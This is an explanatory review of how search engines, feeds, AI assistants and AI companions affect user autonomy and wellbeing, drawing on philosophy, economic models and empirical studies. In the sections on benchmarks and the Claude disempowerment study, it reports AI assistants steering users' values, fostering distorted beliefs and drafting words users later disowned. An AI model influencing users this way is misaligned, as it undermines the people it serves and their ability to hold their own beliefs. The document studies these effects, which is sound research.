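# Benefit and user autonomy in search, feeds, AI assistants and AI companions, and what the evidence says about safeguards

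## What autonomy, agency and wellbeing mean

People use search engines, recommendation feeds, AI assistants and AI companions to look things up, pass the time, get work done and talk. All of these products are useful, but critics say they also weaken users' control over some part of their lives, such as what they believe, how they spend their time, which skills they keep or whom they are close to. Philosophers and psychologists call this kind of control autonomy, or self-government. The term has several meanings, and a product can strengthen autonomy in one sense while damaging it in another.

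Each product takes over a different step from the user. A search engine such as Google takes over finding. The user types a query, and the engine returns a ranked list of pages or an AI-written answer based on them. A recommendation feed such as TikTok's takes over selecting. It picks the next video or post from an enormous stock, mostly by predicting what will hold the user's attention, without the user having to ask. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT takes over composing. It writes the email, code or argument, and the user decides how much to check and keep. An AI companion, a chatbot that people use for emotional connection whether or not its maker intended that, takes over responding. It supplies the attention and replies that the user would otherwise look for in a friend, partner or counsellor.

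### Autonomy and its parts

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence for governments, defines autonomy as self-rule, the ability to set goals that reflect one's own values and to act on them. It has two sides, authenticity and agency. Authenticity concerns whether a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own or the product of manipulation or deception. Agency is the opportunity, ability and freedom to carry out one's choices. Competence (understanding, planning and self-regulation) supports both, since people need it to judge their reasons and to act on them.

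Suppose someone decides to give up meat after watching a series of videos. If the videos lied, the decision is less authentic. If the videos were honest but the nearby shops sell only meat, the person lacks agency. If they mean to cook lentils every night but spend the evening on their phone instead, the problem is self-regulation, which is part of competence.

A person can also lack autonomy in one part of life and have it in the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) gives the example of addicted smokers, who run their lives in general but may be unable to control this habit. It also distinguishes basic autonomy, the status of an adult who can answer and speak for themselves, from an ideal that perhaps nobody reaches. Most complaints about feeds and chatbots are, like the smoker's problem, about losing control of one habit. A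 person who cannot stop scrolling still has basic autonomy, and may manage their money and friendships well.

### What makes a choice one's own

The most influential account of authenticity comes from the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who started from the fact that people have desires about their desires. Wanting to keep scrolling is a first-order desire, while wanting not to be moved by that desire is a second-order one. On Frankfurt's account, people act freely when they are moved by the desire they want to be moved by and endorse it wholeheartedly. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his account as a model of autonomy. Gerald Dworkin originally held a similar view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, he later required only the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a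 desire.

Critics found two problems. The first is that it is unclear what identifying with a desire means. If it means merely admitting that one has the desire, then addicts identify with their cravings. If it means approving of the desire, then people are not autonomous about faults that are plainly their own. The second problem is a regress. Whoever manipulated a person's desires may also have manipulated how that person reflects on them, and appealing to a further level of reflection only raises the same problem again. Some philosophers therefore count reflection only if it came about in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes others who hold that people govern themselves only if their motives respond to a wide enough range of reasons for and against what they are doing.

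Relational accounts of autonomy come from feminist philosophers who objected to the picture of the autonomous person as a self-made man who needs nobody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* distinguishes a causal version, in which parents, teachers and friends strengthen or stunt a person's capacity for autonomy, from a constitutive version, in which social conditions are part of what autonomy is. Marina Oshana, who defends the constitutive version, requires real power over the choices that shape one's life, so a slave lacks autonomy even if they feel contented. The causal version is easier to accept. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (2020) argues that constitutive accounts lead to perverse conclusions when autonomy is used to limit paternalism. People whom a definition counts as non-autonomous have less protection against others who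 want to run their lives.

In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou extend the relational idea to AI. If relationships and tools partly make up the self, then an assistant that drafts a reply before its user has thought of one saves time but also intercepts the user's initiative. The paper is a conceptual argument and doesn't measure how often this happens or how it affects people.

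Self-determination theory, a theory of motivation developed by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, treats autonomy as a basic psychological need and stresses a sense of ownership over one's actions. Researchers can measure that sense with a questionnaire, which is a large practical advantage. The drawback is that people still feel ownership over their actions when manipulation is hidden well enough that they don't notice it.

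### Wellbeing, freedom and self-reliance

Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for them. Most studies measure it by self-report, asking about mood, life satisfaction, loneliness or anxiety. Wellbeing and autonomy don't always go together, since people sometimes freely make bad choices, and a deceived person may be cheerful. Yet some philosophers link the two. John Stuart Mill counted autonomy among the elements of wellbeing. Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, goes further and proposes that satisfying a preference makes a life go better only if the preference is authentic. On that view, a rise in reported mood doesn't prove that a product is good for its users. High engagement (clicks, messages or time spent) doesn't prove it either, unless one assumes that people want whatever they choose.

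Freedom of choice concerns what a person can do without obstruction and with the means at hand, while autonomy concerns the desires behind their choices. A feed with a billion videos gives its user more to choose from than any television schedule did, but that doesn't show whether the user's choices are their own.

Autonomy does not require self-reliance. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, points out that people can decide on reflection to bind themselves to others. Someone who follows a doctor's advice or lets a spouse handle the taxes is still governing themselves. Dependence becomes a problem for autonomy when people did not choose it, cannot end it, or can no longer tell whether the help is good.

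### Nudges, manipulation and coercion

Products influence people in several ways, and the safeguards that regulators and companies propose also influence them. A nudge changes behaviour by changing how options are presented, without removing any of them. For example, an app might stop after each episode and ask whether to continue.

*Autonomy and Ulysses Arrangements* (Radoilska, 2012) cites Robert Nozick's analysis of coercion as changing people's intentions through credible threats. Consumer apps seldom do this. An employer who tells staff to use an AI tool or lose their jobs comes much closer.

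Manipulation steers people by deceiving them or by working around their reasoning. It is hardest to distinguish from nudging. Colburn (2011) offers one useful test in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, which argues that covert influence, meaning influence the person is necessarily unaware of, undermines autonomy. A fake countdown clock on a shopping site is covert in this sense, because it works only on shoppers who believe it is real. A default setting, however, may work just as well on someone who knows about it. Autoplay is harder to classify, since everybody can see it happening and it still keeps people watching. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* lists it among the designs that risk infringing autonomy. If it does, it does so by damaging self-regulation, and telling users about it may not help much.

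### Testing the definitions

A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years and can no longer cross town without it has lost a skill and some self-reliance. The driver has probably gained agency, because they can now reach places they would once have avoided. They have lost little autonomy, because they still choose their destinations as freely as before. They would have lost more autonomy if they had wanted to keep the skill, or if the navigation company had routed cars past its advertisers' shops without telling drivers.

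One objection to this relaxed view comes from the Cosmos Institute essay, which treats autonomy as a capacity that people build by practice. On that account, a tool that makes judgements for its users deprives them of practice. The objection applies more strongly to some tools than others. Route-finding serves a goal the driver has already set, whereas weighing up whether to leave a job is part of setting goals. A person who always hands over such decisions gets out of practice at something more central to self-government.

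A student who locks their phone in a timed box at eight every evening has fewer options for the next three hours but, on most accounts, more autonomy. The box is a commitment device, a tool people use to restrict their own later choices. The classic example is Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and live. Radoilska notes that the ropes gave him a new option, because without them he could only stay away or die. She adds that a series of such arrangements lets people influence who they become, as when somebody who dislikes their own idle weekends books a cinema ticket every Tuesday. In Frankfurt's terms, the phone lock helps the student act in line with their second-order desire.

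It matters who sets the lock. If the phone's maker imposed the same lock against the student's will and for the student's good, that would be paternalism, which needs a separate justification. A lock that will not open in an emergency is also worse than one that will, because it prevents the student from acting on a good reason they did not foresee.

The last case is the hardest. Someone with no interest in bodybuilding installed a video app two years ago. They now watch little besides bodybuilding videos, enjoy them, and say they are glad to have the interest. The feed did much to shape that interest. On a strict version of Frankfurt's view, there is nothing to object to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on such views even an addict is autonomous if they do not object to the addiction.

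Writers on adaptive preferences are harder to satisfy. Jon Elster's example is a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that he never wanted them. The fox doesn't notice his preference changing, and for Colburn this covertness is what makes the change bad. A reply, *Colburn on covert influences* (2011), maintains that his argument fails to show anything wrong with preferences formed this way. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (2026), on the Blog of the APA, explains the difficulty well: if preferences are genuine and their content is harmless, any fault must lie in how they were formed, but outside influence alone cannot be the fault. Everyone's tastes have outside causes, such as the music an older sister played.

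The fox is also an imperfect model for the bodybuilding fan, because the fox's options had shrunk, whereas the fan can still look up anything. A better test is whether the fan would stay interested after learning how the feed chose the videos and what it was built to maximise. If so, the case against the feed is weak. If the interest lasts only because the fan doesn't know these things, Colburn's worry applies. Asking users how satisfied they are can't distinguish between the two cases.

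### Measuring autonomy and reading the evidence

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure autonomy, agency or wellbeing in people's use of these systems, and few studies follow users for long. Bengio and colleagues report that there is no consensus definition of autonomy for interactions between people and AI, that autonomy is difficult to assess in practice, and that outsiders have little access to data on real use.

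*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt so far to measure whether AI assistants support agency, and it shows why agreement on what counts as support is hard to reach. It uses "agency" more broadly, for the capacity to wilfully shape one's future by acting in one's environment. The researchers wrote scoring rules for six kinds of behaviour that they think support agency, including asking clarifying questions, encouraging learning and leaving important decisions to the user. One AI model generated 500 simulated user requests for each kind, and another graded the answers of 20 assistants, which generally gave low to moderate support. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation. In that part of the test, a simulated user might care more about palindromic numbers than about money, and an assistant lost marks for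 steering the user back towards money, though many people would call that good advice. The researchers say that opinions vary widely on what counts as support. Their benchmark also scores only what assistants write and doesn't measure how it affects the people who read it.

Most research therefore measures a proxy, such as a skill test without the tool, hours on an app, a loneliness questionnaire or a shift in opinion. The strength of the evidence depends first on the study's design. A randomised trial assigns the product by chance, so a difference between the groups at the end is due to the product or to luck, and luck tends to produce smaller differences in larger trials. A correlation is weaker evidence that the product caused the difference. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of 666 people in which heavier users of AI tools rated their own critical thinking lower, but people who already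 disliked hard thinking may have used the tools more often. Studies often give the size of an effect in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around the average. If loneliness scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, an effect of 0.2 is a change of 2 points. If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.2 moves a person from the middle of the group to ahead of about 58% of it, and an improvement of 0.5 moves them ahead of about 69%. Researchers often call 0.2 small, but a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people, and it can matter a lot when a product has hundreds of millions of users. A trial with forty participants that finds no effect has ruled out only very large effects.

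## When a benefit costs autonomy

The critics' complaint about all of these products amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. The product helps by taking over a step.
2. Taking over the step weakens one of the user's capacities or gives the supplier influence over the user.
3. Users would not endorse that loss if they thought about it.
4. The loss recurs from product to product because makers can observe how much people use something, but not how much they value it on reflection.

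The claim about what makers can observe turns the argument from a description of a flaw in particular products into a prediction that the flaw will keep coming back, even in products from well-meaning companies.

### Compared with what?

A product takes over a step from its user only if the user would otherwise have taken it. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft an appeal against a refused insurance claim hands over some work and some practice if they would have written the letter themselves, but if they would have let the matter drop, they hand over nothing and gain agency. The company can't tell from its logs which is the case. Similarly, an evening with an AI companion may replace a call to a sister or an evening of television.

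Doing without help also has risks, so the unaided user is not a neutral baseline. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, describes a dilemma in which people who face complex decisions alone may be overwhelmed and lose agency, while people who accept AI support may lose autonomy to whoever arranges their options. Control groups in randomised trials help show what people do without the product, but only for the length of the trial and usually only while everybody else keeps using it.

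### Delegation as a form of self-government

Delegating can itself be an exercise of autonomy, as when someone lets a spouse handle the taxes, and this is the best objection to the claim that delegation weakens people. *Self++* (2026), a design framework for AI in extended reality, holds that delegating to an AI preserves autonomy only if the AI carries out a policy the user has chosen and the delegation is explicit, revocable and open to renegotiation.

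*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, reaches a similar view. It defines an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it leads people to false beliefs, value judgements that are not authentically theirs, or actions that conflict with their values. Losing a skill or deferring to someone doesn't count in itself. For example, a doctor controls a patient's prescriptions and shapes what the patient believes about their health, which creates a potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest.

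The objection is strong, but it doesn't resolve two worries. One is that the right to take a task back is of little use to someone who can no longer do the task or judge the result. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, call the relevant capacity domain-specific autonomy, meaning self-governed action within a particular field of skill or expertise. A radiologist who accepts whatever the software marks on a scan may no longer govern her own diagnoses, even if she runs the rest of her life as before.

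The other worry is that the supplier could influence users' choices, even if they lose no skill. For example, an assistant that books flights could favour airlines that pay its maker.

Sharma and colleagues also estimated how often such risks arise by having an AI model classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025. It classified 0.076 percent of them, or about one in 1,300, as having severe potential for distorted beliefs. Moderate or severe potential for any kind of disempowerment appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in less than 1 percent of those about software development. These figures mostly concern influence within a single conversation, so they can't show whether a person's skills fade over months of use.

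### What people endorse

People welcome delegating some tasks to AI. For *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults who had used AI to each rate nine of 45 tasks from work and everyday life. People were more willing to hand over communication and travel tasks than tasks involving mental health, physical health or their jobs. They wanted more automation where they trusted the AI agent and expected to save money, and less where they feared life would become less fulfilling.

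The researchers conclude that people often want the AI to do much of the work while a human stays involved or has the final say. Their data support the wish for AI to do much of the work better than the wish for human involvement or control. Among written answers from people open to at least some automation, 66 percent asked for help or collaboration and 48 percent asked the AI to do the task itself, with some answers counted as both. Only 9 percent explicitly reserved review, choice or final authority for the user, though others may have taken that authority for granted. The tasks were hypothetical, so the survey shows what people expect to endorse, not how they feel after a year of delegating.

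The evidence on feeds is mixed. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems account for 31 percent of participants' social media use, meaning use they would not have chosen in advance. Yet about 42 percent of participants did not want to change how much they used their phones, and most felt that their phone made life better. People can also overuse a feed and still benefit greatly from it. For example, someone who watches videos for ninety minutes may wish they had stopped at sixty but still prefer ninety minutes to none.

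Some users of AI assistants do express regret. Sharma and colleagues found people who had sent messages drafted by Claude and later felt that the words were not their own. They detected such actions, which were out of line with the user's values, in 0.018 percent of conversations. That is probably an undercount, because people who regret a message have little reason to go back and tell the chatbot. However, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. The researchers suggest that this could reflect a "robust human desire to defer". If people still want to defer after thinking it over, the argument fails for them, but an immediate thumbs-up doesn't show that they have thought it over.

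### What makers can observe

Companies that optimise for clicks, watch time or messages usually rely on revealed preference, the assumption that what people choose shows what they want. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare them to a party host who refills an empty bowl of crisps. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. Refilling a salad bowl would carry less risk. Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues (2023), in *Human bias in algorithm design*, argue more generally that algorithms that learn from behaviour misread preferences when psychological biases drive the behaviour.

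One reply is that makers could learn more about what users value if they tried, by surveying them, tracking who stops coming back, and studying why people behave as they do. *The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) argues that algorithms should infer the mental state behind an action, not just predict the next action. If a company could learn what its users value but prefers not to, it has a problem with its incentives that better measurement alone won't solve.

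A deeper objection is that users may not have formed considered preferences yet. *Beyond expert users* (2026) tests AI shopping agents on simulated customers who form opinions about a product's features only during the conversation. The agent has up to five turns, and the customer then picks an item from the agent's report. Leading language models failed to help these customers develop their preferences, even though the simulation made the job easier by assuming that customers never forget an opinion. If real people work this way, the maker sometimes has no preference to measure in advance. The product then helps shape what its user wants, which makes it harder to judge whether that preference is authentic.

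### Three kinds of cost

Even where the argument holds, the cost can arise in three ways that people often confuse.

A trade-off is *unavoidable* when the benefit and the loss are the same event. A student who has an essay written for them doesn't get the practice of writing it. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) describes an extreme version, in which an AI is so much more intelligent than its users that they must either let it decide or give up a great deal to keep their freedom. Redesign can't remove such a trade-off, so the user can only decide which side matters more, and the answer may differ from task to task.

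A *wrong measure* causes the user an avoidable loss. If a feed keeps people watching by making it hard to stop, a different selection from the same videos might have served them better. Users would lose nothing from the change, though it may cost the company money.

In a *collective trap*, people use a product that they wish did not exist, because staying away while everyone else uses it would be worse. This can happen even to people who have perfect self-control and know exactly how the product works.

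These differences affect which remedy is likely to work. Clear information may help the student choose, and a better target may fix the feed. A trap needs a change that reaches many people at once, because anyone who leaves alone is left out.

### The impulsive and the reflective self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan built a mathematical model of the wrong-measure problem. In their model, a platform whose only goal is to make its users happy can still make them worse off.

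In the model, a user watches one item after another and has two selves. The reflective self cares about what the time is worth. The impulsive self reacts faster and simply goes on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it. Four quantities describe the session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could be doing instead during the same time.
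- *q*, the span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, the pull, is the chance that an item makes the impulsive self carry on without thinking. The paper calls this moreishness.

A session has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v−W from each. Then it has had enough, but the user can leave only when an item fails to catch the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1−p) items on average, which bring no value and cost W each. The expected session length T and the expected net value S are therefore:

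T = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

S = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app. If S is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero.

Suppose that an item is worth 3 and the alternative is worth 1. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its content.

| Content | q | p | Items watched (T) | Net value to user (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
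| Longer span | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Stronger pull | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 5 |
| Pull at the user's limit | 0.8 | 10/11 | 15 | 0 |
| Pull beyond the limit | 0.8 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 (no visit) |

The longer span and the stronger pull each double the session from five items to ten. The longer span doubles the user's benefit and the stronger pull halves it, but a platform that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If the platform keeps adding pull, sessions grow until they reach fifteen items, when the user gets nothing from them. The paper proves that, in general, when only pull changes, engagement peaks exactly where the user's net value is zero. At a pull of 0.92, a visit would be worth −1.5, so after a steady rise in engagement, one of the platform's heaviest users would delete the app.

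Pull can benefit the user, because gripping videos may also be better videos. If an item's value rises from 3 towards 4 as pull rises from 0 towards 1, with the span still at 0.8, the user is best off at a pull of about 0.55, where a visit is worth about 11.5 instead of 10. Engagement is a good guide to the user's benefit only up to that point, because it keeps rising until pull reaches about 0.94, where the user's gain has vanished.

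Engagement can be a poor measure of value even when items have no extra pull. A ten-part tutorial keeps people longer than one short video that answers the question, but may be worth less to them. The paper shows that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value when no item has much pull and all items are worth about the same. To check whether these conditions hold, a platform could ask people how long they meant to stay. In the stronger-pull example, they would have wanted five items but watched ten. The platform could also count visitors, because longer sessions among fewer people suggest pull.

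The model is theoretical, and its numbers don't come from a real platform. It assumes that every item comes from the same distribution, that users can predict what a visit will be worth, and that they don't change, so it leaves out habits and acquired tastes. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is close to Frankfurt's view and open to similar doubts. For example, someone who disapproves of all leisure on reflection might live better by acting on impulse more often.

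### Users who try to steer the algorithm

Users in this model can only stay or leave, but real users also try to teach their feeds what to show. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model to include this teaching. The reflective self now decides whether to engage with an item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The algorithm learns from what users accept and refuse.

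One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them and keep them listening longer. Refusing the singer's songs means less enjoyment now but teaches the algorithm to play calm music later. This is worthwhile only if the listener looks further ahead than r(b)/(r(b)−r(a)) interactions, where r(b) is the reward from the better item and r(a) the reward from the tempting one. With rewards of 10 for calm music and 8 for the singer, the threshold is five interactions. If the singer's songs are worth 9.5, it is twenty. Listeners who don't look that far ahead accept everything and get the feed that suits the platform. The formula applies when so many other users prefer the tempting item that the algorithm offers it by default.

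Steering is easier when the listener can send a signal that takes a little effort. Suppose the listener can press a button to show disinterest, pressing it takes 1 unit of effort, and the singer's songs keep them listening twice as long as calm music does. The threshold then falls from five interactions to 3.5. The button helps because the listener can show what they want without refusing as many songs.

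The same reasoning applies to chatbots. A therapy chatbot that mainly affirms its user may prolong conversations while delaying progress, and the user has to decide whether pushing back is worth the effort. This result is also theoretical. Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm fully knows their strategies, and leaves out the creators who supply the content. The model shows that a button can help when the algorithm responds to it, but not that the buttons in today's apps help.

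### Products that people wish did not exist

The evidence for collective traps is better and comes from an experiment with real money. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to deactivate their TikTok or Instagram account for four weeks. The researchers would later draw an offer at random, and a student would receive it only if their answers implied that they would accept, so students had good reason to answer honestly.

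The students answered this question under three conditions. In the first, everyone else kept using the app. In the second, the researchers would also offer to pay all the other participants at the same university to deactivate. In the third, all participants, including the student, would deactivate together, and students could either demand money or offer to pay for this. The researchers truthfully told the students that they would carry out the mass deactivation if they recruited two-thirds of the students at that university.

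The average values below come from *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief on the same experiment.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment users wanted if others stayed | $55 | $47 |
| Payment users wanted if others also had an offer to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Amount users would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
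| Amount users and non-users together would pay for everyone to leave | $43 | $9 |

The fall from $55 to $39 is an ordinary network effect, since an app is less useful with fewer friends on it. The shift to a negative value is more surprising. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's existence on their campus. They used it because being the only one without it would have been worse. When asked why they kept using an app they wished didn't exist, 40 percent of the TikTok users and 76 percent of the Instagram users mainly cited the fear of missing out.

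This undermines revealed preference in a different way from the crisps example. The party guest eats more than they want, whereas the student may have no lapse of self-control and use Instagram exactly as much as is sensible given what their friends do. The $47 is a real valuation of using the app compared with being left out, but not compared with a campus where nobody has it.

The researchers ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or misunderstood the questions. Students still placed a positive value on map apps when everyone would lose access. Students may also have doubted that the mass deactivation would happen. According to the study's 2023 working paper, they put the chance at about 45 percent for Instagram, and those who thought it more likely valued the app's existence even more negatively.

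The size of the trap is less certain than its existence. When asked directly, 57 percent of Instagram users preferred a world without the app, but only 33 percent of TikTok users did, far fewer than the 60 percent in the money task. Perhaps many students would like a month-long break shared across campus but would not want TikTok gone for good. The average of $6 for Instagram is also small. College students are heavy users with dense social circles, so older adults and children may answer differently.

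Whether a trap reduces autonomy depends on which part of autonomy is meant. The trapped student's beliefs and motives may be entirely their own, in which case their authenticity is intact. They lack agency, because they cannot get the option they prefer by acting alone. But everyone's options depend on what other people choose, and wanting others to give something up is not obviously part of governing oneself. Shutting TikTok down across a campus would free the students who feel trapped, but it would also take the app away from the two in five users who did not want it gone.

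## How search ranking and AI answers shape beliefs

Search engines save time. In *A Day without a Search Engine*, Chen, Jeon and Kim (2010) took a random sample of real search queries and had people look for answers either on the web or offline, with library sources. Successful searches took an average of 7 minutes online and 22 minutes offline. People always found an answer online, but failed 10 to 13 percent of the time offline. Library sources scored higher for trustworthiness and web pages for relevance, and overall source quality was about the same. Outside an experiment, few people would visit a library to settle such questions, so search engines often provide answers that users would otherwise have gone without.

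Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, estimated this benefit in dollars. They asked Americans whether they would give up a type of product for a year for a stated sum, and varied the sum to find the amount that half would accept. It was about $17,500 for search engines and $320 for social media. The offers for search were hypothetical, so the exact figure is not very reliable. Respondents would also have lost access while everyone else kept it, which may have inflated the figure, as it did for TikTok and Instagram in the campus experiment. Still, the gap is so wide that people almost certainly value search engines more than social media.

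### Rankings and votes

People mostly open the results a search engine lists first, so whoever controls the ranking might be able to influence their beliefs. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson tested this in five randomised experiments with 4,556 undecided voters. They published the results in 2015, and Epstein (2023) reprinted the paper in testimony to the US Senate.

In the first three experiments, people in San Diego read short biographies of Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, the candidates for prime minister in Australia's 2010 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the two on a mock search engine, which listed the same 30 real web pages for everyone but in different orders. One group saw the pages favouring Gillard first, another saw those favouring Abbott first, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither. Afterwards, everyone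 chose again. A fourth experiment repeated the test online with 2,100 people from across the United States.

The researchers measured the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the candidate the ranking favoured. Of the 1,400 people who saw a biased ranking in the online experiment, 701 chose that candidate before searching and 961 afterwards, an increase of 37 percent. The favoured candidate's share of the group rose by 19 percentage points. Increases in the three San Diego experiments ranged from 37 to 63 percent, but each experiment had only 102 participants.

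These are large effects on people who knew almost nothing about the candidates and had no other source of information. The fifth experiment was more realistic because it took place during India's 2014 general election, with 2,150 undecided voters who rated their familiarity with the three main candidates at about 8 out of 10. The increase was 10.6 percent. Since each of the three groups saw a ranking that favoured a different candidate, about a third of participants should have preferred the favoured candidate from the start. A 10.6 percent increase on that third is three or four undecided voters in every hundred.

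A shift in voting preferences like the one Epstein and Robertson measured could decide a close election, but only if the real search ranking were as lopsided as the experimental one, undecided voters used it to research the candidates, and the shift lasted until they voted. Epstein and Robertson asked people for their choice straight after the search, so they didn't measure whether the shift lasted. They also didn't test whether Google ranks pages about candidates this way.

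Epstein's later experiments found similar effects. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, replicated the shift with 3,600 people in 39 countries while testing designs meant to weaken it. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, only admitted people without strong views on the topic and found shifts of 18 to 31 percent in opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking and whether people are born gay. The replications share a lead author and much of their method. They make it more likely that the order of results influences people who haven't made up their minds, but they add little evidence about real elections.

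A biased ranking is hard to spot. In one of the San Diego experiments, the researchers moved one opposing result to third place, and no participant showed any awareness of the bias. This looks like the covert influence that Colburn thinks undermines autonomy. But unlike a fake countdown clock, a biased ranking may still influence people who notice the bias. In the national experiment, the increase was 45 percent among the 120 people who noticed and 36 percent among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

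### What Google shows and what people choose

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) examined what Google shows people in practice. Around the 2018 and 2020 elections, several hundred Americans installed a browser extension that saved the results Google showed them. The researchers compared the news sites in those results with the ones people went on to visit. They scored each site from −1 to 1, depending on whether mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans shared it on Twitter. The table gives the gap between the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

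| Gap in news partisanship | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Search results people followed | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All news people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed people on the political left and right much the same news, and their search terms and personal characteristics largely explained the small differences. The news they chose to read differed more than the news Google showed them. Unreliable news sites appeared on about 2 percent of result pages in 2018 and on less than 1 percent in 2020.

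This is good evidence against a filter bubble in Google Search, meaning personalised results that confine people to views they already hold. The study covered only desktop computers, and it scored whole sites, so it would miss a slanted article on a mainstream site. More importantly, it can't rule out the influence that Epstein and Robertson studied. If Google favoured one candidate in everybody's results, Republicans and Democrats would see the same bias, so the gap between them would be zero. Experiments have shown that a biased ranking can change undecided people's views, but it is plausible, not established, that rankings do this on a large scale in everyday use.

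### Remembering where to look

Another worry is that people stop remembering what they can look up. In 2011, Betsy Sparrow and colleagues reported in *Science* that people remembered less of the information itself, and more about where to find it, when they expected to have access to it later. This became known as the Google effect. It is a form of cognitive offloading, or handing a mental task to an outside aid. They also reported that hard general-knowledge questions made people think of computers, which made them slower to name the print colour of words such as "Google".

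The colour-naming result has replicated poorly. Camerer and colleagues failed to reproduce it in 2018, when they repeated 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. A further replication, *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020), did not find clear evidence of it either. The memory result has held up better. Schooler and Storm found in 2021 that people remember saved information less well than deleted information, but only if they think the saving is reliable. In a related study, *Digital amnesia*, people remembered artworks they had screenshotted much less well than artworks they had only looked at.

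These experiments show that people forget particular items over short periods, not that years of using Google weaken memory in general. Remembering where to find something can also be a sensible use of limited attention, and it reduces people's autonomy no more than using an address book does. The drawback is greater when people need background knowledge to judge what they find. Someone who knows nothing about a drug can look it up in seconds but may not notice that the page is wrong.

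### Sticking with the default

Many people also leave the choice of search engine to whoever set up their browser. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, tested how much this matters in a field experiment with American desktop users. Requiring Google users to choose a search engine raised the market share of Microsoft's Bing by only 1.1 percentage points, so most were not staying with Google just because switching was a nuisance. The researchers paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks. These users came to think better of Bing, and many wanted to keep it. When the researchers changed people's default from Google to Bing, many did not change it back.

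Most Google users therefore choose Google when asked, but they have a poor idea of the alternative, and many will accept whichever engine the browser opens. In a later version of the paper, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) estimate that Bing's market share would double if people paid attention, knew how good each engine was and could switch without effort. These findings are direct evidence from everyday use that a supplier can steer a choice users think of as their own. The harm to each user is probably mild, because they can switch in a minute and may be about as well off with either engine.

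### When the engine writes the answer

A ranked list leaves users to open pages and compare them. Google now does part of this for them. Its AI Overview summaries appear alongside the results of many searches, usually at the top, and its AI Mode replaces the list with a conversation.

People click on search results less often when Google shows an AI summary. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analyses browsing data from early 2025, from which the Pew Research Center had already published the main figures. Users clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to pages with an AI Overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. This comparison can't show that the summaries caused the difference, since Google may display them mainly for questions that need little reading.

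A randomised trial has shown that Google's AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside websites. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), 1,065 Americans installed a Chrome extension for two weeks. It left Google unchanged for one group, removed all AI Overviews for another and sent every search to AI Mode for a third. On searches that triggered an overview, people clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search when they could see the overview and 0.61 times when the extension had removed it. The effect came almost entirely from overviews at the top of the page. People searched equally often with or without overviews. In a later summary of the trial, Agarwal and Sen add that people who clicked through also spent about as long on the sites in both cases.

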